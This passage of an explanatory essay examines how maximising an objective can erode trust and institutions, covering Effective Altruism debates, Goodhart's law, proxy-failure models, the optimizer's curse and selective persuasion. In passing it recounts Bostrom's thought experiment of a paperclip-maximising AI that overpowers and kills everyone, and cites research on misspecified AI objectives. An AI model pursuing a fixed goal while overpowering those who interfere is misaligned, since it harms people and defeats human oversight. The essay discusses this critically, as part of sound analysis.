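# How single-minded maximising can damage the trust and institutions it depends on

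## What it means to maximise among other people

A maximiser is an agent that always picks the option that scores highest on its objective. Its maximand is the quantity it tries to make as large as possible, such as profit for a firm, votes for a campaign, or lives saved for some charities. A maximiser's situation changes as it acts, because other people notice what it is doing and start to treat it differently.

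Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and do what helps others most. Since 2016, some EA writers have worried that a person or group pursuing one objective as hard as possible can wear away the trust, friendships, promises and shared rules needed to achieve it.

Suppose a fundraiser writes appeal letters for a charity that hands out mosquito nets, and she wants to make total donations (her maximand) as large as possible. She can send an accurate letter, which should bring in $40,000, or one that makes the nets sound several times more effective than they are, which should bring in $50,000. If she is a strict maximiser, the exaggeration matters to her only so far as it changes the total, now or later. But her donors give because they believe what fundraisers tell them. Americans donate about $500 billion a year, roughly 2% of gross domestic product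 (Schubert and Caviola, 2024, *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind*), and very few of those donors can check on the nets.

### Outcomes and rules

Whether she may send the second letter depends on one's moral theory. Consequentialism is the view that acts are right or wrong according to their outcomes. Utilitarianism is the version that counts total wellbeing. A utilitarian might well use the donation total as a stand-in for wellbeing, reasoning that more money buys more nets, which means fewer deaths from malaria.

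Under consequentialism, whether the exaggerated letter is wrong depends on its consequences, which include donors' lost trust. *Deontology and virtue ethics as "effective theories" of consequentialist ethics*, an EA Forum post, points out that choosing each act by its consequences works straightforwardly where one can compute them. Humans mostly can't, so the post treats rules and virtues as good approximations for people to use.

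A naive consequentialist acts on a direct calculation of outcomes that leaves out indirect harms such as lost trust. The standard example is a doctor who kills one patient to give her organs to others. *Naive consequentialism as a thought terminating cliche* reports the utilitarian reply that such a doctor would endanger everyone's trust in medicine and so do more harm than good. The fundraiser who counts only the extra $10,000 makes the same mistake on a smaller scale.

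Deontology is the family of views on which some acts are wrong however much good they would do, and most deontologists would include lying to donors among those acts. A side constraint is a related idea. It is a limit on what one may do, such as "do not lie", that one does not weigh against good outcomes. A person can accept side constraints and still maximise within them. For example, a fundraiser with a constraint against lying rules out the false letters, then sends whichever true letter will raise the most.

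Scott Alexander, in the blog post *What Deontological Bars?*, uses the term "constraint consequentialists" for people who try to improve the world except where that would break a hard-and-fast rule. Alexander's main example is the rule against assassinating elected leaders, even very bad ones, and the post gives two reasons for it. The would-be assassin may be wrong about what would happen next. Even if the assassin is right, far more people believe they are brilliant forecasters than really are, so the only stable arrangement is for everyone, including the brilliant forecasters, to refuse to act on such forecasts. Both reasons are about outcomes, so someone who follows a rule that looks deontological may still be a consequentialist. Much of the later argument concerns whether other people can tell the difference.

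### Institutions, and why they are easy to exploit

In the broad sense, an institution is any shared arrangement that works because most people respect it. Promising is one example. Saying "I'll meet you in the café at noon", unlike the forecast "I'm usually there at noon", gives the listener grounds to cross town, but only because people who say such things mostly turn up. Friendship, professions, markets and law are also institutions, as is donors' habit of believing appeal letters. Police and courts enforce the law, but friendship has no such enforcement and charitable appeals have only a little, so both depend heavily on people's willingness to respect them without being forced.

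The trust that makes an institution useful also makes it worth cheating. An exaggerated fundraising letter raises money because most fundraising letters are honest. If every fundraiser in a town lied, people would throw all the letters away.

In an invented example, a hundred fundraisers each raise $100,000 a year from the same pool of donors. A fundraiser who exaggerates raises an extra $20,000, but donors catch some of the exaggeration and become warier of everybody, which costs each of the hundred $500. Each fundraiser therefore has an incentive to exaggerate, because doing so brings in a net $19,500, even though it costs the group $50,000 in lost donations and leaves it $30,000 worse off overall. If all of them exaggerate, each gains $20,000 but loses $500 a hundred times over, and so raises only $70,000.

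An unselfish maximiser who is confident in her cause can have the same reason to cheat as a selfish one. A fundraiser who cared equally about every charity's income would send the honest letter, because exaggerating would lose the charities $30,000 overall. But suppose she believes that a dollar to her charity does ten times as much good as a dollar to the others, which is the sort of comparison EA encourages people to make. She then counts her $19,500 gain as $195,000, against the $49,500 that the other ninety-nine lose between them, and so she exaggerates. Any ratio above about two and a half would be enough. The other ninety-nine may think just as highly of their own charities, in which case all hundred exaggerate in good conscience and end up at $70,000.

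That sum depends heavily on the $500, which is a made-up figure, but the mechanism behind it is familiar. *Commonsense good, creative good* describes people catching vegans in an untruth about how good the food is, and then wondering whether vegans are also lying about the health effects. Trust in vegans as a group falls, including trust in those who never exaggerated. How far it falls in real cases is an empirical question.

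It is also hard to say when an institution works well enough that people are obliged to follow its rules. Alexander tries the rule "Don't be the first person to defect from a generally functioning norm", where to defect is to break a rule that others are keeping. This forbids assassination, but not a case close to the fundraiser's, in which Alexander considers emphasising the benefits of a very effective charity on the blog and leaving out the downsides. The internet clearly has no functioning norm against mild misinformation, but Alexander thinks a good theory should still forbid this.

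Alexander's best attempt at a repair is to avoid whatever would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm has broken down so far that abstaining would mean cooperating while an enemy defects. Under this rule, a country may keep an army, but a blogger may not mislead readers, because other bloggers' misinformation isn't aimed at that blogger and doesn't doom those who stay honest. Alexander then worries about a blogger who loses 10% of subscriptions to less scrupulous rivals, decides that 10% isn't enough to justify joining them, and admits to not knowing what number would be. The fundraiser is in a similar position, since rivals who exaggerate take some of her donations.

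### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who warn against maximising may be worried about any of three problems, and a fix for one may do nothing for the others.

One problem is that the objective may be wrong. The fundraiser's total leaves out whether her donors could afford their gifts, and whether the money would otherwise have gone to a better charity. This hardly matters while she works at an ordinary pace, because ordinary ways of raising money are mostly harmless. The harder she pushes, the more likely she is to use methods that raise the total but do badly on what it omits. Cotton-Barratt (2022) makes this case in *Don't Over-Optimize Things*, and recommends both thinking longer about the purpose and sometimes optimising less hard for it. The problem can arise without other people, as when a hermit ruins his soil by trying to grow the greatest possible weight of turnips.

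A separate claim is that pursuing an objective hard can change how other people behave, even when the objective is exactly right. Suppose donations to the net charity were all that mattered. Donors who sense that every friendly word in a letter is there to get them to give will read the next one less sympathetically, and some will stop opening the letters. Choosing a better objective would not bring them back, but taking their reactions into account might, if the fundraiser can predict them well enough.

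Consequentialism might be fine for one person to accept but bad for that person's whole group to accept. Philosophers call the theory "self-effacing" for someone if that person's not accepting it would bring about the best outcome. Venkatesh (2022), in *Is act-consequentialism self-effacing?*, argues that an argument suggested by Derek Parfit and Peter Railton fails to show that the theory is self-effacing for individuals, but that a slightly different argument may succeed for groups.

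The fundraiser may be careful, give full weight to lost trust, and never exaggerate. But if she then teaches ten thousand recruits to raise as much as they can, some will forget to consider the effect on trust and others will misjudge it. Donors can't easily tell her letters from theirs, so they will trust all the letters less, however good her own judgement is. She can therefore consistently believe that maximising donations is right and that teaching others to do it is a mistake.

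### The debate from 2016 to 2026

Philosophers were arguing about self-effacing theories long before EA existed. Venkatesh cites Bernard Williams, who counted self-effacement against consequentialism in 1973, and Parfit and Railton, who used it to defend consequentialism in 1984. The debate within EA is more recent and has mostly taken place in blog posts.

The discussion starts in November 2016, when *Integrity for consequentialists* (Christiano, 2016) offered a precise definition of integrity to people who want to commit fully to consequentialism. More posts followed in 2022 on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. In June, Cotton-Barratt warned about over-optimising. In September, Manheim (2022), in *"Doing Good Best" isn't the EA ideal*, answered Holden Karnofsky, then a leading EA grantmaker, who had argued that EA is about maximising but has avoided most of the harm this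 could cause because its members often don't really maximise. Manheim replied that EA doesn't require maximising and that a maximising outlook was already doing substantial damage. In October, Gavin Leech and Jan Kulveit, in *We can do better than argmax*, proposed spreading resources over several options according to one's confidence in each, instead of putting everything into the top one.

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 made the subject a practical concern for EA, because the exchange's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of EA's largest donors. Cotton-Barratt returned to the subject in 2024 with *On Wholesomeness*, three essays that grew partly out of reflection on EA's major mistakes, and defended choosing what feels wholesome as a guide to doing good. In June 2026 Elias Schmied argued in *A simple argument for trying less hard* that people unsure whether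 their work helps or harms need clear judgement, and that intense effort clouds it.

### The main positions

These positions overlap, and some writers hold more than one of them.

- Maximising is itself dangerous, because nobody understands the good well enough to put everything else aside for one measure of it.
- Only bad maximising is dangerous, since anyone properly aiming at the best outcome would count lost trust as a cost and would usually keep their word.
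- Maximisers should bind themselves, taking on constraints they cannot later argue their way out of, so that other people have reason to rely on them.
- People who want to do good should aim for enough of it, and leave room for the other things they value.
- Maximisers should search less hard, settling on a pretty good option or spreading their bets, because the top-scoring option is often the one whose score is most misleading.

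## How a slightly wrong objective turns effort into damage

Cotton-Barratt invented an example to show how a harder search can produce worse answers. Alice is going to be late for a meeting in a nearby city, so she tells her assistant Bob to get her there as fast as possible. Bob first compares a taxi, which takes about 90 minutes, with a train, which takes 100 including the wait and the trips to and from the stations. Alice assumed he would then book the taxi, but Bob is eager to prove himself, so he keeps looking. A helicopter would take 65 minutes. A driver willing to speed could get her there in 60, and speeding to the helipad would cut the helicopter trip to 57. Bob finally plans to clear the street outside as a runway for a private jet and have a skydiving instructor jump with Alice onto the hotel roof.

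The later plans are faster but much worse for Alice, who cares about the bill once it reaches thousands of dollars and really doesn't want to risk arrest or injury. She didn't mention any of this because it makes no difference to the choice between a taxi and a train. Journey time is a decent guide to which ordinary option Alice would prefer, but a terrible one once Bob considers plans involving runways. This is an example of Goodhart's law: a measure that tracks what we want tends to stop tracking it once we push it hard as a target.

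Cotton-Barratt divides Bob's job into two stages. Bob first has to reflect on the purpose, which means working out what counts as good in this case, and then optimise for it, which means finding the option that does best by that standard. Only the second stage feels like optimising, so it is easy to skimp on the first. Cotton-Barratt suggests that reflection should often take between 3% and 30% of the time, and gives a toy calculation in which the ideal share is about 12% if every doubling of the time spent reflecting makes the result 10% better.

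A hard search also throws away knowledge that Bob doesn't know he has. He thinks of taxis and trains first because they are common, and they are common because they are usually cheap enough, legal and safe. If he picks one, he gets those qualities without asking for them. The parachute plan has no such history, so it may fail any requirement that Alice forgot to state.

Cotton-Barratt thinks hard optimising sometimes makes sense. In the final of a chess tournament, the aim is to win and the players know all the rules, so they may as well search as hard as they can for the best move. Searching hard also helps when some options may be hundreds of times better than others, because someone who settles early could miss most of the value. EA's case for comparing charities often rests on differences of that size, which makes it awkward for the movement to search less.

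### An objective nobody can define

Unlike Bob, who could have phoned Alice to ask what she really wanted, people trying to do the most good have nobody to ask. In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, Karnofsky (2022) writes that he long considered EA's core ideas too solid to be worth arguing about, but that two premises changed his mind.

Maximising X means putting everything else aside for X. A maximiser will therefore break or neglect other things, some of which may matter in ways the maximiser hasn't noticed. In effective altruism (EA), X is the amount of good done, which nobody can reliably define or measure. EA members disagree about it deeply. Among those focused on the long-run future, some think it would be better with more people in it, and others think nearly the opposite. At most one of these camps can be right. If both maximised without reservation, at least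 one would be putting all its effort into a mistake, and each would have reason to treat the other as an enemy.

The argument about the objective depends on how literally one takes "everything else". It doesn't rely on Karnofsky's call for moderation or his worry about what a low-integrity minority could do to the movement. A fundraiser who maximises donations will still look after her donors' trust as far as it brings in money. So one needs to know which things a maximiser will sacrifice, and when the losses outweigh the gains.

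### A model of proxy failure

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell published a model of this problem in 2020. They had AI systems in mind, but Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* applies the model to any simplified target, such as test scores that stand in for education.

In the model, the state of the world is a list of *n* numbers, each giving the level of some feature that makes the world better. True utility depends on all *n* features. The proxy, which the maximiser pursues, depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is less than *n*. Each feature has a minimum level. Each also uses up resources, which limits how much of everything the world can have at once.

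Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the maximiser settles on a state where the proxy is as high as possible, every feature the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value. Suppose instead that an omitted feature were above its minimum. The maximiser could lower it slightly, which would free resources without changing the proxy, and spend those resources on a feature the proxy counts. This would raise the proxy, so it couldn't have been at its maximum.

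Neth illustrates this with a world of two features, happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*). True utility is *x* + *y*, both floors are 0, and the resource limit is 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, so each extra unit of either feature uses twice as much of the resource as the one before. The best state within this limit has about 3.32 of each, for a total utility of 6.64. Suppose beauty is hard to measure, so the maximiser pursues happiness alone, starting from a world with 3 of each. The table shows one route it could take.

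| Stage | Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| First unit of beauty given up | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Second unit given up | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first, maximising the proxy brings true utility close to its maximum. After that, each gain in happiness requires giving up more beauty than the last, until the final step trades a whole unit of beauty for 0.08 of happiness. Someone watching only the happiness column would see steady progress throughout.

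The theorem alone doesn't show that maximising the proxy does harm. If the world had started with 2 of each, for a total of 4, the same process would still have ended at 4.25, an improvement. So the argument needs a further condition, and Neth disagrees with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell about what it should be.

Their condition, "Compactness", concerns the set of all states that reach a given level of true utility within the resource limit, ignoring the floors. For every level, this set must be closed and bounded, which means roughly that nobody can keep going in one direction forever without either dropping below that level or running out of resources. If Compactness holds, maximising the proxy will push true utility below any given level, provided that the floor of some omitted feature is low enough.

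Neth finds Compactness too weak because the floors may not be low enough. The world that started with 2 of each satisfies it, yet maximising happiness improved that world. Neth also finds Compactness too strong because it excludes every utility function that limits how bad things can get, and proxies can fail in a world with such a limit.

Neth proposes two replacements. "Minimal Balance" holds if, in every feasible state where true utility is highest, at least one omitted feature is above its floor. Maximising the proxy will then miss the best outcome. "Actual Balance" is stronger, and holds if some omitted feature is above its floor today and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today. Maximising the proxy will then eventually leave the world worse than if the maximiser had done nothing. The world that starts with 3 of each meets this stronger condition, since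 no feasible state without beauty scores above 4.25, but the world that starts with 2 of each doesn't.

Actual Balance seems plausible for many of the things people care about. A university department that maximises its number of publications might gain from publishing slightly less significant papers, but if the papers had no significance, no number of them would compensate. Neth concludes that the metrics used in EA and cost-benefit analysis are proxies, and that decision procedures that maximise them are often self-defeating in the long run.

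The long run may be very long, though. Neth points out that the theorem gives no rate at which things get worse. A charity evaluator that ranks charities by deaths averted per dollar leaves out a great deal, but it controls too little of the world's resources to push friendship or beauty close to their minimum. It is probably still in the upper rows of the table. The theorem applies more strongly within a single life or organisation, where one objective can take up all the time and money.

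The proof also assumes that every feature takes resources to maintain. Some features bring in at least as much as they take, and a maximiser that understands this has a reason to keep them. For example, a fundraiser who understands how much she relies on donors' trust has a reason to protect it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a maximiser can reach the true optimum by constantly updating the proxy to cover the features that currently matter most and least, while holding the other features fixed. But as Neth objects, this requires measuring every feature and its effect on true utility, and people who could do that wouldn't need a proxy.

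Neth's model leaves out other people's reactions. *Limits of Optimization* (Carissimo and Korecki, 2023) accounts for them in its three limits on optimising social systems: the model of the system may be inaccurate, the user may choose the wrong objective, and the optimising may itself change the system or the user's idea of what is best.

### How small an error is enough

In a stronger version of the argument, from August 2022, EA as a whole is like a misaligned AI. The comparison builds on a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a superintelligent AI with the goal of making paperclips kills everyone and uses their bodies as raw material. On this view, EA maximises happiness, and pursuing any goal that differs even slightly from what humans value will lead to a dystopia if the pursuer has enough power, so EA does good at present only because it lacks that power.

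The paperclip AI has one goal, never reconsiders it and overpowers anyone who interferes, whereas EA consists of thousands of people who disagree about the goal, argue about it in public and can leave. A defender of the comparison can answer that the movement's power may grow faster than its understanding, and that agreement among its members would make things worse. That is a reason to want members to pursue different goods, but a defender who gives it also concedes that the movement isn't yet the single-minded agent in the thought experiment.

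Not every slight error in the objective is fatal. Suppose the maximiser in Neth's two-feature world counts both happiness and beauty, but gives happiness 10% too much weight. True utility is then 6.64, which to two decimal places is the best possible. Giving happiness double its proper weight lowers true utility only to 6.47, but leaving beauty out altogether lowers it to 4.25. At least in this example, a maximiser can get the weights somewhat wrong without losing much, and the serious damage comes from giving no weight to something that matters. Bob made this kind of mistake when he gave no weight to Alice's safety.

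### Why the top estimate is too high

Even a maximiser with exactly the right objective has to estimate how well each option would do, and those estimates contain errors. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimate does worse than estimated on average, even if no individual estimate is biased. This happens because options rank highest partly on merit and partly because their value was overestimated.

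The effect is easiest to see when every option is truly worth 0. Suppose the estimates are independent and normally distributed around 0, with a standard error of 1. The highest estimate will average 0.85 with three options, about 1.5 with 10, and about 2.5 with 100. The chosen option is still worth 0, so searching through more options only increases the overestimate.

This can do damage when acting on the estimate means giving something up. Suppose that taking the option that looks best among those 100 means breaking a promise, which does 1 unit of harm. The maximiser expects to gain about 1.5 units overall but actually loses 1.

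Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate towards what one would have expected before seeing it. If all the estimates are equally noisy, this lowers the scores but usually keeps their order, so the maximiser chose sensibly but expected too much. The order can change when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose charities' true values average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A well-studied charity has an estimated value of 2 with a standard error of 0.5, and a speculative one has an estimated value of 4 with a standard error of 3. The corrected estimates are 1.6 for the well-studied charity and 0.4 for the speculative one. A maximiser who skips the correction will choose the speculative charity, and more generally tends to favour the options people understand least.

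The correction is straightforward in this example because very large errors are rare. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes cases where the gap between the measure and the true goal has heavier tails than the goal itself, meaning that extreme errors are more common than extreme successes. Selecting harder on the measure can then become useless, because the top options score well through error. In worse cases, the expected true value falls as selection gets stricter. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a mathematical example of this harm, in which maximising the measure also maximises the error, and the largest errors tend to occur with the smallest true values.

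Which of these cases applies to doing good is an empirical question. A rough estimate that multiplies five guesses could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand, while real projects probably don't often differ that much in value. If so, the projects at the top of a long speculative list deserve a lot of suspicion.

### Pushing hard when unsure of the direction

The errors described so far exist before the maximiser starts work. *A simple argument for trying less hard* adds that effort can create new ones, because the harder people push towards a goal, the more they distort the evidence to justify it and the less attention they have left to question it. Schmied thinks this matters most for longtermists, people who try to improve the long-run future, since they often can't tell whether their work does good or harm. Most of Schmied's examples come from AI safety, where a badly designed regulation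 could make matters worse, activists could turn people against their cause, and safety research could speed up the technology it was meant to make safe. Schmied quotes Karnofsky, who works in the field, as putting the odds of doing good at worse than 51 to 49.

The argument depends heavily on the odds, as some invented numbers show. Suppose each unit of effort has a 51% chance of doing 1 unit of good and a 49% chance of doing 1 unit of harm, for an expected gain of 0.02. Doubling the effort would double the gain if the odds stayed the same. But if working twice as hard impairs someone's judgement enough to lower the chance of doing good to 49%, the expected result is a loss of 0.04. Someone handing out mosquito nets, with perhaps a 90% chance of doing good, could lose the same two percentage points and still nearly double the expected benefit by doubling their effort.

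The weak step is the claim that effort distorts judgement. The claim is believable, but Schmied calls it well known in psychology without citing a study or estimating the size of the effect. Schmied also leaves open whether the arguments for trying even harder outweigh this one.

One commenter on the post points out that questioning one's own direction is also hard work, so the advice should be to work less hard at "rocketing in a particular pre-determined direction". This seems right, and it brings the argument close to Cotton-Barratt's advice to spend more of the effort on reflection. Another commenter doubts that individual judgement matters much if the group as a whole judges well, as a court can reach the truth even though each lawyer argues for one side. Schmied answers that markets correct mistaken people by putting them out of business, whereas nobody gets direct feedback about the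 long-run future. The same commenter objects that doing less isn't neutral, since failing to help also has consequences. Schmied accepts this and doesn't recommend doing nothing.

### The charge against utilitarians at AI companies

In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that utilitarians at AI companies who count every sentient being's wellbeing equally are maximising the wrong thing. If AIs turn out to be sentient and can get more pleasure than humans from the same resources, this objective favours giving the resources to AIs, even if humans die out. Hendrycks grants that perhaps none of the people named in the essay would endorse extinction, but he fears they would accept some risk of it for the sake of a vast amount of AI wellbeing.

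In Neth's model, human survival is a feature that the objective leaves out, so a powerful enough maximiser would let it fall to its lowest possible level whenever it competed with total wellbeing. But this is an error only if human survival matters for some reason beyond the wellbeing it brings, which a committed utilitarian denies. Readers made this point on the EA Forum in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*. One complained that the essay treats impartiality as refuted because its conclusion is unwelcome, when slave owners would also have found impartiality's conclusions unwelcome. The same reader noted that utilitarians can have reasons to want humans to survive and stay in control, since AIs may have no wellbeing, or may suffer.

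The evidence about what people at AI companies believe is thin. It includes one researcher's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior. Much of the rest concerns who has shared a house with, or married, a prominent figure in EA, which is weak evidence of what anyone would do with a powerful AI. In November, Williams (2026) extended the criticism to EA as a whole, arguing in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement is too open to handing the future to AI.

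The AI Frontiers essay recommends "Eigenism", the theory that we should care about others in proportion to how closely we are connected to them. This replaces the utilitarian formula with another that may also leave things out. A commenter on the EA Forum reports that a paper on Eigenism gives the family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from other cultures combined.

### Uncertainty as a safeguard

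Arden Koehler, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, replied under Karnofsky's post that one of the two premises might solve the problem the other creates. People who know they are confused about what is good will prefer approaches that do well under many views of it, try several at once, and avoid alienating anyone who could help them work it out. Koehler compared this with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal to make AI safe by keeping it unsure of its goals.

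Neth's two-feature world shows that the reply is partly right. Suppose a maximiser is certain that happiness matters, and thinks beauty is equally likely to matter just as much or not at all. To maximise expected value, it gives beauty half the weight of happiness, and ends up with 3.74 of happiness and 2.74 of beauty. If beauty does matter, true utility is 6.47, close to the best possible 6.64. If beauty doesn't matter, the maximiser has 3.74 of happiness when it could have had 4.25. A strict maximiser would accept this fairly small loss to guard against the chance that beauty matters, without any appeal to moderation.

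But the maximiser hedges here only because each extra unit of happiness costs more than the last. If every dollar did the same amount of good however much a cause had already received, the maximiser would give everything to the cause with the highest expected value, however unsure it was. It also stops hedging when its beliefs are very lopsided, and gives beauty nothing once its confidence that beauty matters drops below about 5%. A theory with enormous stakes can have a similar effect, because a 1% chance that something matters a thousand times as much outweighs near-certainty about everything else.

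Another commenter under Karnofsky's post, who works in operations research (the mathematical study of good decisions), suggested a more cautious method called robust optimisation. The planner sets a range for each uncertain quantity, then picks the plan that does best in the worst case within that range. The commenter admitted that this "punts the problem" to choosing the range, and the result in the two-feature world does depend on that choice. If beauty's weight could be anywhere from half that of happiness to equal to it, the method keeps 2.74 units of beauty. If the weight could be anything from zero up, the method keeps no beauty, because in the worst case beauty is worthless.

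The bigger difficulty is that people can only hedge between possibilities they have thought of. Bob might have been unsure how to balance speed against cost, hedged between them, and still hired the driver who speeds because he hadn't considered the risk of a crash. Karnofsky's first premise was about things that matter in ways the maximiser hasn't noticed, and the maximiser gives those no weight, however humble it is about the rest.

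The part of Koehler's reply that helps here is the advice not to alienate people who could be useful. Alice would have stopped the parachute plan as soon as she heard of it. A maximiser that tells others its plans and listens to their objections can learn about features it has missed, as long as they still trust it enough to speak frankly.

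## How steering people costs a maximiser their trust

A fundraiser with the right objective and sound estimates of what each letter would bring in could still do damage by maximising, because her donors may notice what she is doing. Cotton-Barratt discussed this problem in *Perils of optimizing in social contexts*, a short post from June 2022 with the slogan "optimizers make bad friends". People don't like being treated as a means to an end. If they sense that someone is steering them somewhere in a conversation, they may react badly even if they would have been happy to go there.

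The post is only about some kinds of optimising, such as working out how to get someone to say yes, how to persuade them of a particular fact, or how to seem cool or impressive to them. It exempts working out how to explain something clearly or help someone feel comfortable and supported. The distinction depends on whether the other person is a willing partner. A tourist who asks for directions wants a clear answer as much as the local wants to give one, but a donor who thinks he is having a friendly chat hasn't agreed to help the fundraiser get $100 out of him.

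A comment under the post suggests that the exemption may be too generous. The commenter tries to maximise the total benefit that both people get from every conversation, and reports that friends find this "somewhat disturbing". This is only one anecdote, but it bothers the friends even though they apparently know about the objective and stand to gain from it.

### Why a chosen fact is weak evidence

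Cotton-Barratt thinks people are often right to penalise someone who steers them. One reason is that a person who wants a particular outcome will choose which facts to share. In the post's example, two students each take 12 subjects. You happen to find out that one got a B+ in chemistry, and you hear the other bragging about an A- in history. You might still guess that the first is the better student, since the second probably picked the best of 12 grades.

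Some invented numbers show how much the picking matters. Suppose a strong student gets an A- or better in 60% of subjects and a weak one in 20%, with each grade independent of the others. If you see one grade at random and it's an A- or better, the odds that the student is strong triple. If you started out thinking strong and weak were equally likely, you should now be 75% confident that the student is strong.

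Now suppose the student chooses which grade to show you. A strong student has at least one A- or better among 12 grades with probability 1 − 0.4^12, which is over 99.99%. A weak student has one with probability 1 − 0.8^12, or about 93%. Seeing an A- or better now favours "strong" by only about 1.07 to 1, so it raises the probability that the student is strong from 50% to just 52%, even though the student told the truth.

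A boast can even count against the person making it. If the student brags about an A-, you can infer that they didn't get a full A. Suppose strong students get an A or higher in 30% of subjects and weak students in 5%. The chance that the best of 12 grades is exactly an A- is then about 1.4% for a strong student and 47% for a weak one, so a weak student is about 34 times as likely to make this boast.

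The grade is weaker evidence even if you only suspect that the student picked it. In the original example, a 50% chance of picking cuts the ratio from 3 to about 1.4, and a 10% chance cuts it to about 2.3. An honest fundraiser who reports the first study she found loses credibility because other fundraisers report the best of a dozen, and donors can't tell which she did. She can recover some credibility by showing donors all the studies, including the disappointing ones.

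### A penalty on top of disbelief

Even if everyone correctly discounts selectively chosen facts, Cotton-Barratt thinks some effort at manipulation will often still be worthwhile, because manipulators know what they are holding back and can judge how much to reveal. Cotton-Barratt therefore recommends a further penalty, so that manipulating people isn't worth trying. Cotton-Barratt doesn't think the penalty needs to be very big, but says people should react more strongly to the manipulation they notice to make up for what they miss.

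Suppose the fundraiser gets an extra $100 by charming a donor, and keeps it even if he later catches on. If he catches on half the time, he must withhold $200 of future gifts each time he does to cancel out her average gain. If he catches on only 5% of the time, he must withhold $2,000. Christiano likewise estimates that a 5% chance of detection calls for a reaction about ten times as large as a 50% chance does.

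Some penalties do less collateral damage than others. In *Considering Considerateness*, Schubert and Cotton-Barratt (2017) suggest that it can be reasonable to withdraw friendliness or cooperation from someone who behaves badly, and that it helps to say openly why. They advise against withdrawing honesty, because onlookers will take a lie as a sign of how you treat people in general. So a donor who feels manipulated can stop giving and explain why, but he shouldn't promise a gift and then not send it.

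### When people don't notice, or don't mind

The donor can't withhold more than he was going to give, which limits the penalty. If he would have given another $500 over the years, the threat of losing it all deters using charm to get an extra $100 from him only if he catches on at least 20% of the time. In general, for the threat to deter steering, the chance of detection multiplied by the value of the future relationship has to be at least as large as the gain.

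A street collector who will never see a passer-by again has nothing to lose by charming him, however perceptive the passer-by is. Gossip can change this. If the passer-by warns ten friends who would each have given $50, the collector could lose $500. The risk of losing trust should therefore deter manipulation most among friends and colleagues and in small movements where everybody talks, and least in one-off dealings between strangers.

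Nobody in this debate has measured how often people notice that they are being steered. Cotton-Barratt's impression is that people, especially smart people, are often good at sensing it, even from very little data. But people could easily form this impression even if it were false, because they can only remember the attempts they noticed.

Another reader of the post objected that smart and powerful people are often happy to be steered. This commenter had studied lobbying in Washington with US trade diplomats, and described a $5 billion industry that supplies decision-makers with research biased in various directions, which they can use to make decisions that fit their own values. The commenter also thought many people in EA might not mind some manipulation, because they already want to do good and have few other places to do it.

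Lobbying shows that steering doesn't always drive people away. A legislator can find a lobbyist useful without trusting him much, because she knows who pays him and which way his research leans, and she can ask a lobbyist from the other side for the opposite selection. Even if she assumes that each study is the most favourable of 12, she can learn something by comparing them. Friends and fundraisers have more to lose by steering people, because they usually want to be taken at their word, often with no rival to correct them.

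The objection therefore narrows the claim. People may put up with an advocate who steers them openly, and may even benefit. A maximiser loses trust mainly by steering people while appearing not to, and only if someone finds out or has grounds to suspect it.

### The organiser who rations time

In *Deontology and virtue ethics as "effective theories" of consequentialist ethics*, Kulveit describes a local EA group organiser with a hidden aim. The organiser decides whom to spend time with by estimating how much each bit of persuasion raises a person's chance of becoming a "highly engaged EA". Kulveit objects that this approach is "not stable upon becoming public", because some of the people the organiser most wants to meet would turn down the conversation if they understood the motive. Kulveit also worries that the organiser may be turning from a thinker into an "idea salesperson".

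This test rules out methods that work only while the other person misunderstands them, but it allows persuasion and even self-interest. Lobbying mostly passes, since legislators keep taking the meetings even though everyone knows what they are for. So does a shop assistant who works on commission.

*bad omens in current community building*, an EA Forum post from 2022, describes students who did see the motive. Its writer complains of organisers who introduced people to EA by reading from scripts and recorded details of conversations in a contact database without asking. One friend said he would "run far" from almost any group that tried to recruit him with a speech someone else had written, however harmless its beliefs. An organiser admitted they would "kind of want to" play any series of moves that would convert a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher.

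The writer had known about EA for years before university, but felt the local group was trying too hard when it offered a bookable walk with a committee member. Later the writer got to know some older members who never tried to convert anyone, and gradually came to accept their ideas.

These are the experiences of a handful of people, so they don't show how common the problem was. But the post explains why an organiser might have little evidence of it even if it were very common. People who leave an introductory talk and never come back rarely say why. If the organiser asks, they may give whatever answer will end the conversation soonest. Others hear from a friend that the group is a cult and never turn up. An organiser can count recruits but not the people who stayed away, so even one who wants to include lost trust in the calculation has no figure for it.

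According to the post, the losses are also uneven. People who are good at working out what matters tend to find flaws in arguments, so they take longer to persuade. Suppose an hour with such a student raises the chance of recruiting her by one percentage point, while an hour with a student who longs for a purpose raises the chance of recruiting that student by ten. An organiser who maximises recruits will spend every hour on the second student. If the first student notices that nobody answered her objections, she has good reason to think the discussion was never about whether the arguments were sound.

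Organisers can come under pressure to steer people even if they aren't maximisers themselves. *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* (2026) is by someone who managed a grants programme for local groups at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) from 2018 to 2021. The programme judged groups mainly by looking for members who had gone on to get a potentially high-impact job. The writer now considers this a mistake, because it gave organisers a strong incentive to push members towards careers the funder would recognise as impressive.

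Many of those organisers also gave members one-to-one career advice. The writer would be wary of sending students to a university careers counsellor whose job depended on which careers the students chose. The writer admits it's hard to say how much the incentive changed the advice. But a student who knew about the funding would have reason to discount the advice even if the organiser had ignored the incentive.

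### One reputation for everybody

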